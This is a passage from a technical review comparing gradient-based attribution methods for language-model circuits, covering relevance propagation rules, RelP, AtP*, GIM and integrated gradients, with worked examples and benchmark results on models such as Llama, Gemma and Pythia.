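This approach grew out of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 for image classifiers. LRP starts with the model's output as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its value. If input i contributes xᵢWᵢⱼ to unit j, then

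Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ × xᵢWᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖWₖⱼ

For example, a unit with a relevance of 5 that received 6 from one input and 4 from another passes 3 back to the first and 2 to the second. Because the shares add up to 1, every layer has the same total relevance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that in a purely linear network, each input's score is exactly the effect of removing it. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) scored attention heads by stopping the propagation partway.

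Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, found a simple way to apply LRP to transformers. They started from input times gradient, which multiplies each activation by its gradient, and showed that this is itself a form of LRP. For an operation that turns x into y, the relevance passes back as

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ R(yⱼ) × (xᵢ / yⱼ) × (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ)

One can then check whether each operation conserves relevance, and change the backward rule only where it doesn't. In code, this means treating certain quantities as constants during the backward pass. The forward pass and the model's output stay the same.

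RelP puts the resulting coefficient ρ into the attribution patching formula in place of the gradient:

score = (a′ − a) · ρ

### Why each rule is needed

The table shows input times gradient for four small examples, first with the ordinary gradient and then with RelP's rules. Conservation requires the attributions of all the inputs to sum to the output.

| Operation | Output | Sum with the ordinary gradient | Sum with the rule |
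|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm of the vector (3, 4), first entry | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Attention head choosing between values 1 and 0 | 0.88 | 1.30 | 0.88 |
| SiLU activation function at −1.28 | −0.28 | 0 | −0.28 |
| Gated neuron with gate 2 and up-projection 3 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

**Normalisation.** Without the small constant ε, RMSNorm ignores scale: doubling a vector also doubles its root-mean-square, so the output doesn't change. Moving along the vector's own direction therefore has no effect, and input times gradient must add up to zero. For (3, 4), the first input gets +0.54 and the second −0.54. Ali and colleagues proved that in LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, the share of relevance that survives is

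1 − Var(x) / (ε + Var(x))

With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, that is about 0.001%. RelP treats the scale as a constant, so the first input gets an attribution of 3/3.54 = 0.85 and the second gets 0. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline would also recover the full amount, but would need the thousands of steps described earlier.

The same rule helps with patching in activations from another prompt. Suppose the residual stream is (5, 0) on the clean prompt and (0, 5) on the corrupted one. The first entry of the normalised vector then falls from 1.41 to 0. The ordinary gradient at (5, 0) predicts no change, while freezing the scale gives a change of −5/3.54 = −1.41, which is exact because both vectors have the same length. Nanda had already recommended freezing the scale for this reason.

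**Attention.** The tokens a head reads affect its output directly, through their values, and indirectly, through the attention weights. In the example, the two tokens have attention scores of 2 and 0, so the first gets a weight of 0.88. The values account for the whole output of 0.88, but the gradient also flows back through the scores, adding 0.21 for the query and 0.21 for the key. Treating the weights as constants removes this excess.

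**Activation functions.** SiLU, a common activation function, is x × σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid, which lies between 0 and 1. GELU has the same form with a different second factor. RelP freezes that factor and differentiates only with respect to x. SiLU reaches its minimum of −0.28 at x = −1.28. The ordinary gradient is zero there, so a neuron at that point gets no score despite its output of −0.28. With the factor frozen at 0.22, the neuron's score is −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, which equals its output. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls this the identity rule, because the relevance passes through the function unchanged.

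**Products.** In Llama and many other recent models, an MLP neuron multiplies a gate by an "up-projection", both of which depend on the MLP's input. If the gate is 2, the up-projection is 3 and, for simplicity, the frozen factor is 1, the output is 6. But input times gradient gives 2 × 3 for the gate and 3 × 2 for the up-projection, or 12 in total. The half rule divides both gradients by 2, which restores the total to 6. Without it, each gated MLP would double the relevance, so a path through ten of them would have its relevance multiplied by 1,024.

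Arora and colleagues proved that with these rules RelP satisfies conservation in Llama without any numerical integration. They also showed that RelP and integrated gradients are equal for linear functions, since averaging a constant gradient changes nothing. The gated neuron isn't linear, but with a zero baseline the two methods agree there too. Integrated gradients gives the gate

2 × ∫₀¹ 3α dα = 3

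which is the half rule's answer.

### How closely RelP matches patching

The main experiment in *RelP* compares estimated effects with those from activation patching, using 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in which the two names swap places. It covers the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of eight models. Each cell below shows two correlations with activation patching, first for attribution patching with a single gradient and then for RelP.

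| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
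| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP did better than a single gradient in 23 of the 24 cases. For MLP outputs, the median correlation across the eight models rose from 0.50 to 0.96, and the largest rise was from 0.006 to 0.956 in GPT-2 Large. The gains for attention outputs were mostly small, because a single gradient already worked well there, and in GPT-2 Small RelP did slightly worse. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP's correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62. These were still higher than the single gradient's, but RelP may not approximate patching well in large models.

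These experiments didn't freeze the attention weights, and GPT-2 and Pythia have no gated neurons, so the improvement in those five models comes from just two changes, one to normalisation and one to the activation function. This is good evidence that much of the distortion arises at a few operations.

The table compares RelP only with a single gradient, so it doesn't show that RelP beats integrated gradients. The same paper compares RelP with integrated gradients once, on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, using 300 examples to find the circuits and 100 others to test them. Circuits of autoencoder features were about equally faithful with either method, although integrated gradients used ten steps. RelP did somewhat better for neurons, and for features when the test removed the autoencoders' error terms for attention and MLPs. As in the tests by Marks and colleagues, the first third of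 each circuit was exempt from ablation, so the comparison provides little evidence about early layers. The firmest conclusion is that RelP gave similar results with much less computation. Arora and colleagues report a clearer advantage in a larger model.

### What the rules leave unrepaired

The ordinary gradient is exact for very small changes, while RelP's rules are exact, for each operation on its own, when the change takes the operation's input to zero. The change made by a counterfactual prompt usually lies between these two cases, where RelP's rules can be less accurate than the ordinary gradient.

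If the counterfactual prompt lowers the gated neuron's gate from 2 to 1.9 and its up-projection from 3 to 2.9, the output falls from 6 to 5.51, a change of 0.49. The ordinary gradient predicts 0.50, while the half rule predicts only 0.25. The shortfall grows with every gated MLP on a path, so RelP may underestimate the influence of early components whose effects pass through many of them. The problem may be mild in practice, because in Gemma-2-2B, where the half rule applies, RelP's correlation for MLP outputs was 0.952, against 0.910 for the single gradient.

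The rules don't solve saturation either. In Sundararajan and colleagues' example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the ReLU is off at x = 2. Freezing its gating factor changes nothing, because a ReLU's gating factor equals its gradient, and both are zero here. RelP therefore gives x a score of 0, although moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1. More generally, RelP will miss the effect of a neuron that is off on the prompt where we take the gradient but on in the other prompt. Integrated gradients is designed for this case, so the two methods differ in more than the amount of compute they need.

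### Recomputing the softmax

An earlier fix from Google DeepMind does deal with saturation in the attention softmax. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for important components that attribution patching had missed. Many were queries and keys of attention heads, apparently missed because the softmax was saturated.

Their solution is to compute the softmax exactly. To estimate the effect of patching a query, they combine the corrupted query with the clean keys, calculate the new attention weights, and use the gradient only from the weights onwards:

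score = Σₖ (new weightₖ − old weightₖ) × ∂m/∂weightₖ

In the softmax example from the previous section, this gives the correct change in the attention weight at once, whereas integrated gradients needed about ten steps. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

Kramár and colleagues also found false negatives caused by cancellation. For example, a component might raise the output by 1.00 directly and lower it by 0.95 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.05. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 5% too large, the score is only 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value.

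GradDrop reduces this problem by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and then averaging the absolute scores. In a 12-layer model, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives the component a score of 1.00 in that pass. With GradDrop's scaling, its final score is about 0.09. That is too high, but a researcher would no longer overlook the component.

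Kramár and colleagues added both corrections to attribution patching, called the result AtP*, and tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted how many forward passes it took to find the components with the largest true effects, including the passes needed to check each candidate. Plain attribution patching beat the alternatives they tried, such as patching random subsets of components, and AtP* did better still. In one test of attention components in the largest model, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. They didn't test integrated gradients.

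GradDrop can require one backward pass per layer rather than a single pass. That means up to 36 passes for the 36-layer Pythia-12B, or about half as many if one reuses intermediate results. Cancellation also depends heavily on the prompt, so averaging over many pairs of prompts removes much of GradDrop's benefit. For neurons scored over many prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching.

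Their method for estimating what the scores have missed may be just as useful. It patches random subsets of the components outside the top K and calculates an upper bound on the largest effect among them. The check doesn't depend on how one chose the top K, so it would work equally well after RelP or integrated gradients.

### GIM's three changes

Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, combine two of the rules above with a new treatment of attention. Their method, whose name stands for gradient interaction modifications, makes three changes to the backward pass:

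1. It freezes the normalisation scale.
2. It halves gradients through products: attention weight times value, query times key, and gate times up-projection.
3. It recalculates the attention softmax at a higher temperature, which makes the weights more even, and uses these weights for the gradient.

The third change is for heads that attend to several tokens carrying the same information. Suppose two tokens have values of 1 and equal attention scores, while a third has a value of 0 and a score 4 lower. Lowering the score of either of the first two mainly shifts weight to the other, so the output barely moves and the gradient is close to zero. Computing the gradient with a softmax temperature of 2 gives the third token 6% of the weight instead of 1%, and the gradient for each of the first two scores more than triples. This example doesn't settle whether a component's attribution should be larger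 than the effect of removing it.

Edin and colleagues' comparisons include integrated gradients, which the main test of RelP did not. In one comparison, they scored the activations in each layer of Llama-3.2 1B separately. They then replaced the highest-scoring activations with averages, which should change the output a lot if the scores are accurate, and did the same with the lowest-scoring ones, which should change it little. GIM was clearly better in the early layers, but integrated gradients was slightly better in the middle and late ones. The patterns were similar for other models and datasets.

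This fits the idea that distortion builds up as the gradient passes through more operations. A gradient for an early layer has passed back through nearly the whole model, so the rules have more distortion to correct. Closer to the output there is less to correct, and averaging along a path works at least as well as the rules.

GIM had a larger lead for input tokens. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, Edin and colleagues measured how far the output of Llama-3.1 8B fell as they removed the highest-scoring tokens. The average drop was 69% for GIM and 50% for integrated gradients. In Gemma-2 2B, however, integrated gradients produced the larger drop, 47% compared with 42% for GIM.

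The changes worked much better together than separately, especially freezing the scale and halving the products. The higher temperature helped in most models but sometimes did harm in Qwen-2.5 1.5B, whose gradients were about a hundred times larger than those of the other models. Edin and colleagues could not explain this. They also acknowledged that the higher temperature may help for reasons unrelated to repeated information. They chose a temperature of 2 using Gemma-2 2B and two of the six test datasets, so the results for that model on those datasets may slightly overstate how well the method works.

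### What frozen parts lose

No gradient passes back through a frozen quantity, so the components that computed it get no credit for computing it. With the attention weights frozen, a head gets credit for the information it moves but not for determining which positions it attends to. Ali and colleagues note that the queries then have a relevance of zero.

Freezing the attention weights could hide a central part of the best-known circuit. In the indirect-object task, one group of heads steers the name movers' attention away from John by changing their queries. With frozen attention weights, these heads would receive no attribution for that influence. The tests in *RelP* used this task but didn't freeze attention, so they don't show how much the rule would worsen the attributions.

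AttnLRP, a method that Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids the problem. It splits relevance equally between the attention weights and the values, then passes the weights' share back through the softmax to the queries and keys. You and colleagues compared it with freezing the weights, using BERT to classify film reviews. The correlation between a token's score and the effect of removing that token was as follows:

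| Method | Single sentences | Longer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen attention weights | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

On single sentences, giving credit to the attention weights made the scores much less accurate by this standard. Freezing them helped mostly in the middle and late layers.

Edin and colleagues found the opposite in their FEVER test on Llama-3.1 8B, where the average drop was 65% for AttnLRP but only 21% for the rules of Ali and colleagues, which freeze attention and normalisation. But that poor result may come from doubled relevance in Llama's gated MLPs rather than from frozen attention, because the rules don't include the half rule. Both comparisons used scores for input tokens, so they don't settle how to treat attention when scoring internal components.

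### Choosing the rules

Another drawback of splitting relevance equally at every product is that the scores depend on the order of multiplication. You et al. give the example of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, the three numbers get scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each number 8 in either case, and setting any one of them to zero lowers the result by 24.

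You and colleagues also built two small attention networks without a softmax that compute the same function in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79, while integrated gradients gave both networks identical scores. However, the scores from integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with the effect of removing each pixel, so being independent of the implementation didn't make them accurate. The objection is also weaker for RelP with frozen attention, because the only product left inside a layer is the one between the gate and the up-projection.

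A more practical problem is that someone has to choose the rules for each architecture. Integrated gradients needs only ordinary gradients, so it works on any differentiable model. LRP needs a new rule for each new kind of layer, and even linear layers have several possible rules. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes defining rules for basic operations instead of whole layers. The software then applies them automatically by working backwards through the graph of operations it records for computing gradients. This saves programming work, but someone still has to choose the rule for each operation.

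Studies that use the name RelP make these choices differently, so a result for one version may not hold for another. The original experiments left attention unfrozen, while Arora and colleagues froze it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also freezes it, but takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt, so the frozen scales and weights come from that prompt instead of the clean one.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses RelP to find neurons involved in subject–verb agreement, but treats the scores only as hypotheses about which neurons matter. It then links the neurons to attention heads with a separate method based on patching, and checks the scores with integrated gradients.

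## Whether the size of the components decides the matter

RelP has its clearest advantage over integrated gradients when researchers score single neurons. For whole attention heads and MLP blocks, an ordinary gradient often does about as well as either. But the tests on small and large components also use different versions of integrated gradients, different ablations and different circuit sizes. These differences may matter more than component size, so researchers may not be able to choose a method by size alone.

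### Single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

The best evidence for RelP comes from Arora and colleagues, who studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and 14,336 neurons per layer. They used four kinds of prompts, such as "The parents" (are) and "The athlete that the managers like" (does), and paired each prompt with a counterfactual that switches the subject between singular and plural. For each kind, they scored components on 300 pairs, kept the k highest-scoring ones as the circuit, and tested it on 40 other pairs. The metric was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one.

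To test a circuit of neurons, the researchers set all the other MLP neurons to their average activations. They left the attention heads running, so the circuit didn't have to perform the whole task alone. They also counted a neuron separately at each token position, so a circuit of 200 neurons may contain fewer than 200 different ones.

RelP's advantage over ten-step IG-activations depended on the component:

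| Component | RelP compared with IG-activations |
|---|---|
| MLP neurons | Better; near-perfect faithfulness and circuit completeness with about 200 neurons |
| Coordinates of the MLP output | More faithful |
| Coordinates of the residual stream | More faithful |
| Autoencoder features of the MLP output | Slightly better |
| Autoencoder features of the residual stream | No better |

A circuit of 200 neurons is small for a model with 458,752 neurons at every token position. It is harder to tell how much of the small size is due to RelP, because Arora and colleagues show the comparison only in graphs. They describe the neuron circuits from IG-activations as "somewhat less sparse" than circuits of autoencoder features.

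The last three rows of the table are evidence against size as the explanation. A coordinate and an autoencoder feature of the residual stream are both single numbers taken from the same place in the model, yet RelP improved the circuits only for the coordinates. One possible reason is that a coordinate's score uses one entry of the gradient, while a feature's score combines all 4,096. Suppose the true gradient is 1 in each of 100 coordinates, and each has an independent error of about 1. For a single coordinate, the error is then about as large as the true gradient. Averaged over all 100, the gradient is still 1, but the error falls to about 0.1. Averaging only helps if the feature points in a direction the model uses, since otherwise the true gradients would cancel out too.

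### A larger gain from redefining the neuron

Arora and colleagues changed both the attribution method and the components. Earlier work had compared autoencoder features with the coordinates of the MLP's projected output, whereas Arora and colleagues scored the neurons themselves. Scoring neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller even with integrated gradients, and using RelP then closed the remaining gap between neurons and features.

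A circuit can need many more output coordinates than neurons to carry the same change. Suppose a neuron's activation rises by 2, and the neuron writes to the stream along the direction (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The output then changes by (1, −1, 1, 1). A circuit of neurons needs one component to carry this change, while a circuit of output coordinates needs all four, and Llama has 4,096 coordinates. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to neurons being the MLP's natural axes, and their scores are consistent with this explanation. Under integrated gradients, the scores of neurons were more spread out and had more outliers than those of output coordinates, so the top few neurons accounted for a larger share of the total.

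This weakens a common argument for training autoencoders, which is that neuron circuits aren't sparse. *RelP* reports that about 100 features account for most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject–verb agreement, whereas about 1,500 neurons account for only half. The comparison, which followed the setup of Marks and colleagues, already used the modified backward rules, so better attribution scores were not enough to make the neuron circuits small. The difference from the Llama result more likely comes from how a neuron is defined, although Pythia-70M is also a much smaller model.

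Arora and colleagues found a similar 100-fold reduction in Gemma-2-2B and a substantial one in Gemma-2-9B. In both models, neurons were competitive with autoencoder features. Their conclusions about these models concern which components to use, so the evidence that RelP beats integrated gradients on neurons still comes from Llama and a single family of tasks.

Later work also finds sparse neuron circuits. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* traces most of subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B to 18 neurons and one attention head. The circuit became sparse during training. After 2,000 steps, it took about 555 neurons at the subject's position to account for half of the behaviour, and by the end it took about 31. Unlike Llama and Gemma, Pythia has no gated MLPs, so gating can't be the only reason for sparse neuron circuits.

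Learned features may still be better in some cases. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses RelP to compare neurons with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP using sparse features. With 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders accounted for more of the model's computation than neurons did, while another did not.

Arora and colleagues also used RelP to trace how Llama names the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 high-scoring neurons they picked 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. On most of 50 similar questions, they could switch the answer from the capital to the state by changing a single neuron. RelP clearly finds neurons that affect the model's answers, but Arora and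 colleagues didn't check whether integrated gradients would have found the same ones.

### Scores without a counterfactual, and scores for edges

For many behaviours, nobody can write matching pairs of prompts. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only the original prompts, with zero as the baseline for each activation. RelP again beat IG-activations, whether the researchers ablated the other neurons by setting them to their averages or to zero. The choice of baseline hardly affected RelP in Pythia-1B. The zero and counterfactual baselines produced identical rankings of the top 50 neurons and shared 944 of the top 1,024.

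Next they scored the edges between neurons, starting from 1,000 high-scoring neurons. The weight of an edge from neuron s to neuron t is

weight = (score of s for t's activation / t's activation) × score of t for the output

RelP reached a faithfulness above 0.8 with about 100,000 edges, which the paper gives as 10% of the candidates. But the paper also puts the number of candidates at up to 500,000, and 100,000 is 20% of that. The 10% figure would be right if one counted every pair of neurons in both directions, although information flows only one way.

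The RelP paper labels the method it compares with RelP "IG-inp.", but the formula it gives is the one for IG-activations with a zero baseline. Unless the code differs from the formula, the test does not evaluate IG-inputs.

The comparison also favours RelP because its winning version passes no gradient through the MLPs between the two neurons, so an edge gets credit only for its direct effect. The formula for integrated gradients includes effects that pass through other neurons. RelP did worse without this restriction, so part of its lead may come from isolating direct effects rather than from its backward rules. Because every edge's weight includes the target neuron's own score, some of the errors of integrated gradients may come from its neuron scores rather than from its treatment of edges.

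### Whole heads and MLP blocks

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on the same tasks and models. Its main circuits consist of edges between attention heads and MLP blocks. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy part and a challenge part.

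For each method, Mueller and colleagues build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They replace everything outside the circuit with activations from a counterfactual prompt and measure faithfulness. The circuit–model distance, or CMD, is then

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

where f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the edges. Lower is better, and a score of 0 means that circuits of every size behave like the full model.

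CMD gives very little weight to small circuits. Mueller and colleagues approximate the integral with the trapezoidal rule, and because the circuit sizes are unevenly spaced, the circuit with 50% of the edges gets a weight of 0.40 and the one with 20% gets 0.20. The five circuits with 2% of the edges or fewer have a combined weight of 0.034. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they include every edge would score 0.75, and random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75.

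Arora and colleagues added RelP to the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Indirect objects | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC easy | ARC challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP (single gradient) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

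Their main text calls RelP the best attribution method on the benchmark, but its average only ties with the single gradient's. They also report the best of several versions of RelP, which gives it a slight advantage. The gap between the single gradient and EAP-IG-inputs is small too. If the circuit with half of the edges had a faithfulness of 0.95 instead of 1, that alone would add 0.02 to the score.

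The result for EAP-IG-activations is much worse, almost entirely because of ARC. Circuits with up to 20% of the edges can contribute at most 0.35 to the score if their faithfulness stays between 0 and 2, so a score of 0.37 on the challenge questions means that even the circuit with half of the edges was unfaithful. Arora and colleagues used the same variant for neurons. In Llama, it did worse than RelP on both the largest and the smallest components.

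### Other models and later entries

The single gradient does not have the same success in smaller models. Averaging the CMD scores from Mueller and colleagues over the tasks for each model gives:

| Model | Tasks | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 2 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
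| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The largest difference in Qwen is on the indirect-object task, where the single gradient scores 0.15 and the two versions of integrated gradients score 0.02 and 0.01. The components are of the same kind in all four models, so their size can't explain why the ranking of the methods changes. The tasks are part of the reason, since only Llama was tested on the ARC challenge. But on the easy ARC questions, all three methods score 0.04 in Gemma, whereas in Llama EAP-IG-activations scores 0.30 and the other two score 0.11. Something about the larger model seems to make this variant perform worse.

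Mueller and colleagues also scored nodes instead of edges. The node circuits all did poorly, because including a node means including all its outgoing edges. Still, integrated gradients improved on the single gradient in 10 of the 11 combinations of model and task.

A further test used a model trained to contain a known circuit and compared the scores each method gave to one edge from the circuit and one from outside it. EAP-IG-activations scored the circuit edge higher 81% of the time, compared with 73% for EAP and 71% for EAP-IG-inputs. Exact patching did so only 28% of the time, which is worse than random scores, so we may not learn much about ordinary models from this test.

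The order also depends on the metric. The benchmark's other score, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher is better, and like faithfulness it can exceed 1. In Llama, the average CPR is 1.23 for EAP-IG-inputs, 0.94 for EAP-IG-activations and 0.80 for the single gradient, which was the best of the three on the previous metric.

GIM, which makes three changes to the backward pass, does better still on CPR. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) reports an average CPR of 2.13 for GIM across the four models, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs, 1.30 for EAP-IG-activations and 0.93 for the single gradient. On CMD, GIM is only about as good as EAP-IG. Modified backward rules can thus greatly improve attributions for whole heads and blocks, at least for finding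 components that help the model answer correctly.

Edin and colleagues consider CMD flawed because it can penalise a method for correctly identifying components that work against the answer. These components have large absolute scores, so they enter the circuit early and lower its faithfulness. The objection is fair for small circuits, which may not yet include the components they counteract, but an accurate circuit still has to include the components that work against the answer.

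Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe eight later entries from three teams. The most successful ones mostly combined existing scores or selected edges more carefully:

- **Ensembles.** One team averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask over the edges. This gave a CMD of 0.04 for Qwen on multiple choice, against 0.05 for the best single method.
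- **Edge selection.** Another team noticed that EAP-IG gave some edges positive scores on some samples and negative scores on others. They removed these edges and treated the choice of circuit as an optimisation problem. Their CMD was 0.08 or less in eight of nine cases, but 0.45 for Llama on multiple choice.

According to Arad and colleagues, the best method depends on the metric. They also point out that nobody has compared the running times.

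### Explanations for the pattern

There is a sound argument that component size should matter. An MLP block's output is a weighted sum of its neurons, so the block's score is the sum of their scores. Independent errors in those scores partly cancel in the sum. With IG-activations, the scores of neurons that move together also add up to the effect of patching the block, so the total can be right even if the method divides it badly among the neurons.

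However, errors don't always cancel. The scores for MLP outputs in *RelP* are sums over all the coordinates, yet in GPT-2 Large the sums computed from a single gradient had almost no correlation with patching results. The errors must have had a common cause, such as normalisation, and affected whole blocks. The test didn't include integrated gradients, but it shows that scores for large components aren't reliable with every method.

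Small components are not always a problem for integrated gradients, either. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* compares RelP's neuron scores in Pythia-1B with those from IG-activations with eight steps. The two methods agreed on 44 of the top 50 neurons, and all 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 of both rankings. Two versions of RelP, with and without effects that pass through later MLPs, agreed on only 42 of the top 50. The comparison with IG-activations is the closest available test to the one in Llama, since it uses the same kind of component, a similar task and the same version of integrated gradients. Pythia-1B has half as many layers as Llama and no gated MLPs, so depth or architecture may explain the different outcome better than size does.

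The number of candidates doesn't explain the pattern either, even if noise does more damage when there are more of them. The benchmark ranks the edges between Llama's thousand heads and blocks, and these edges outnumber its hundreds of thousands of neurons at one token position. The counting rule that gives 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small gives between 0.8 and 1.6 million in Llama, depending on how one counts the keys and values that its heads share.

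Differences between the tests probably explain much of the pattern. Arora and colleagues look for circuits of a few hundred neurons, so mistakes at the top of the ranking greatly affect the result. CMD depends mainly on circuits with 20% or 50% of all edges, which can perform well despite many such mistakes.

The ablations differ too. Arora and colleagues score neurons by the change from a counterfactual prompt but test the circuits with average activations. The benchmark uses counterfactual activations for both. In Llama, using averages to score the edges almost doubled the single gradient's CMD, from 0.08 to 0.15, so such a mismatch can matter as much as the choice between RelP and integrated gradients.

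To separate these explanations, one could score the same MLP neurons in Llama, on the same prompts, with RelP, IG-activations and conductance. Both path methods should use 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. The results would point to different causes:

| Outcome | Likely reason for RelP's lead |
|---|---|
| IG-activations catches up as the steps increase | Ten steps were too few |
| Only conductance catches up | Moving the activations in a straight line distorts the scores |
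| Neither catches up | Averaging ordinary gradients is the wrong way to choose neurons |

Summing each method's neuron scores within each MLP block would then give a score for the block. If integrated gradients produced good circuits of blocks but bad circuits of neurons, with the same prompts and ablations and at comparable circuit sizes, then component size would matter.

With 1,000 steps, conductance needs about 1,000 passes per pair of prompts. IG-activations needs 32,000 because it treats each of the 32 MLPs separately, but a few dozen pairs might be enough. The passes for conductance would also provide the scores for IG-inputs. IG-inputs did better than IG-activations on Llama's heads and blocks, but Arora and colleagues didn't try it on Llama's neurons.

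## Whether a score should match the effect of removing a component

Calling a score noisy or inaccurate assumes a correct score, and researchers have used three standards for judging correctness. Tests on single heads and layers compare each score with the effect of patching the component. Conservation requires the components' scores to sum to the total change in output. Comparisons of circuits ignore the size of the scores and only check whether the selected components are faithful. The three standards agree if the components' effects add up, but they conflict when two components do the same job.

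### A pair in which either part is enough

Take a network with two components, x and y, and the output

F = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

Both components are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so this is an OR gate. The methods score the pair as follows:

| Method | Score for x | Score for y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching one component out of the clean run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
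| Patching one component into the corrupted run | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Single gradient on the clean prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, one component moving | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, both moving together | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The output changes by 1 between the two prompts, so only the last row satisfies conservation. But its score of ½ for x is wrong as a prediction of the effect of removing x, which leaves the output unchanged.

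Faithfulness is easier to satisfy. A circuit that contains only x or only y is perfectly faithful. Selecting components by the exact effect of removing each one would leave out both, and the resulting circuit would have a faithfulness of 0. This is one way an approximate method could find better circuits than exact patching. EAP-IG did so on the category task, although nobody has shown that redundancy was the reason. The circuit that contains only x still fails the test of circuit completeness, because y produces the full output when x is removed.

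Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, extend this argument to whole circuits, which they describe as combinations of three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and the inputs of an ADDER gate contribute separately. The smallest circuit that satisfies each test then contains these inputs:

| Gate | Smallest faithful circuit | Smallest complete circuit |
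|---|---|---|
| AND | All | Any one |
| OR | Any one | All |
| ADDER | All | All |

To fix this, they measure each edge in both directions, by patching corrupted values into the clean run and clean values into the corrupted run. They tried this in GPT-2 small on three tasks, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing these circuits did more damage than removing circuits of the same size chosen by patching only the clean run, though both kinds were about equally faithful. The improvement was largest for edge attribution patching, whose single gradient is zero for both inputs of an OR gate. They didn't test EAP-IG, which should miss fewer of these edges because its path changes both inputs.

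This kind of redundancy seems to occur in real circuits. When Chen and colleagues compared their gates for the indirect-object task with the heads' known roles, the OR gates almost always combined heads with the same role. However, they acknowledge that without a gain in faithfulness, it is hard to show that the more complete circuits are better.

### Redundancy inside an attention head

The same problem can arise within a single head. A head's output o is the sum of the values v that it reads from the tokens, each multiplied by an attention weight s. The softmax computes these weights from the attention scores a. If each value is a single number, the gradient of the output with respect to one attention score is

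∂o/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × (vⱼ − o), where o = Σₖ sₖvₖ

Raising a token's attention score pulls the output towards that token's value. If the output already equals that value, the gradient is zero.

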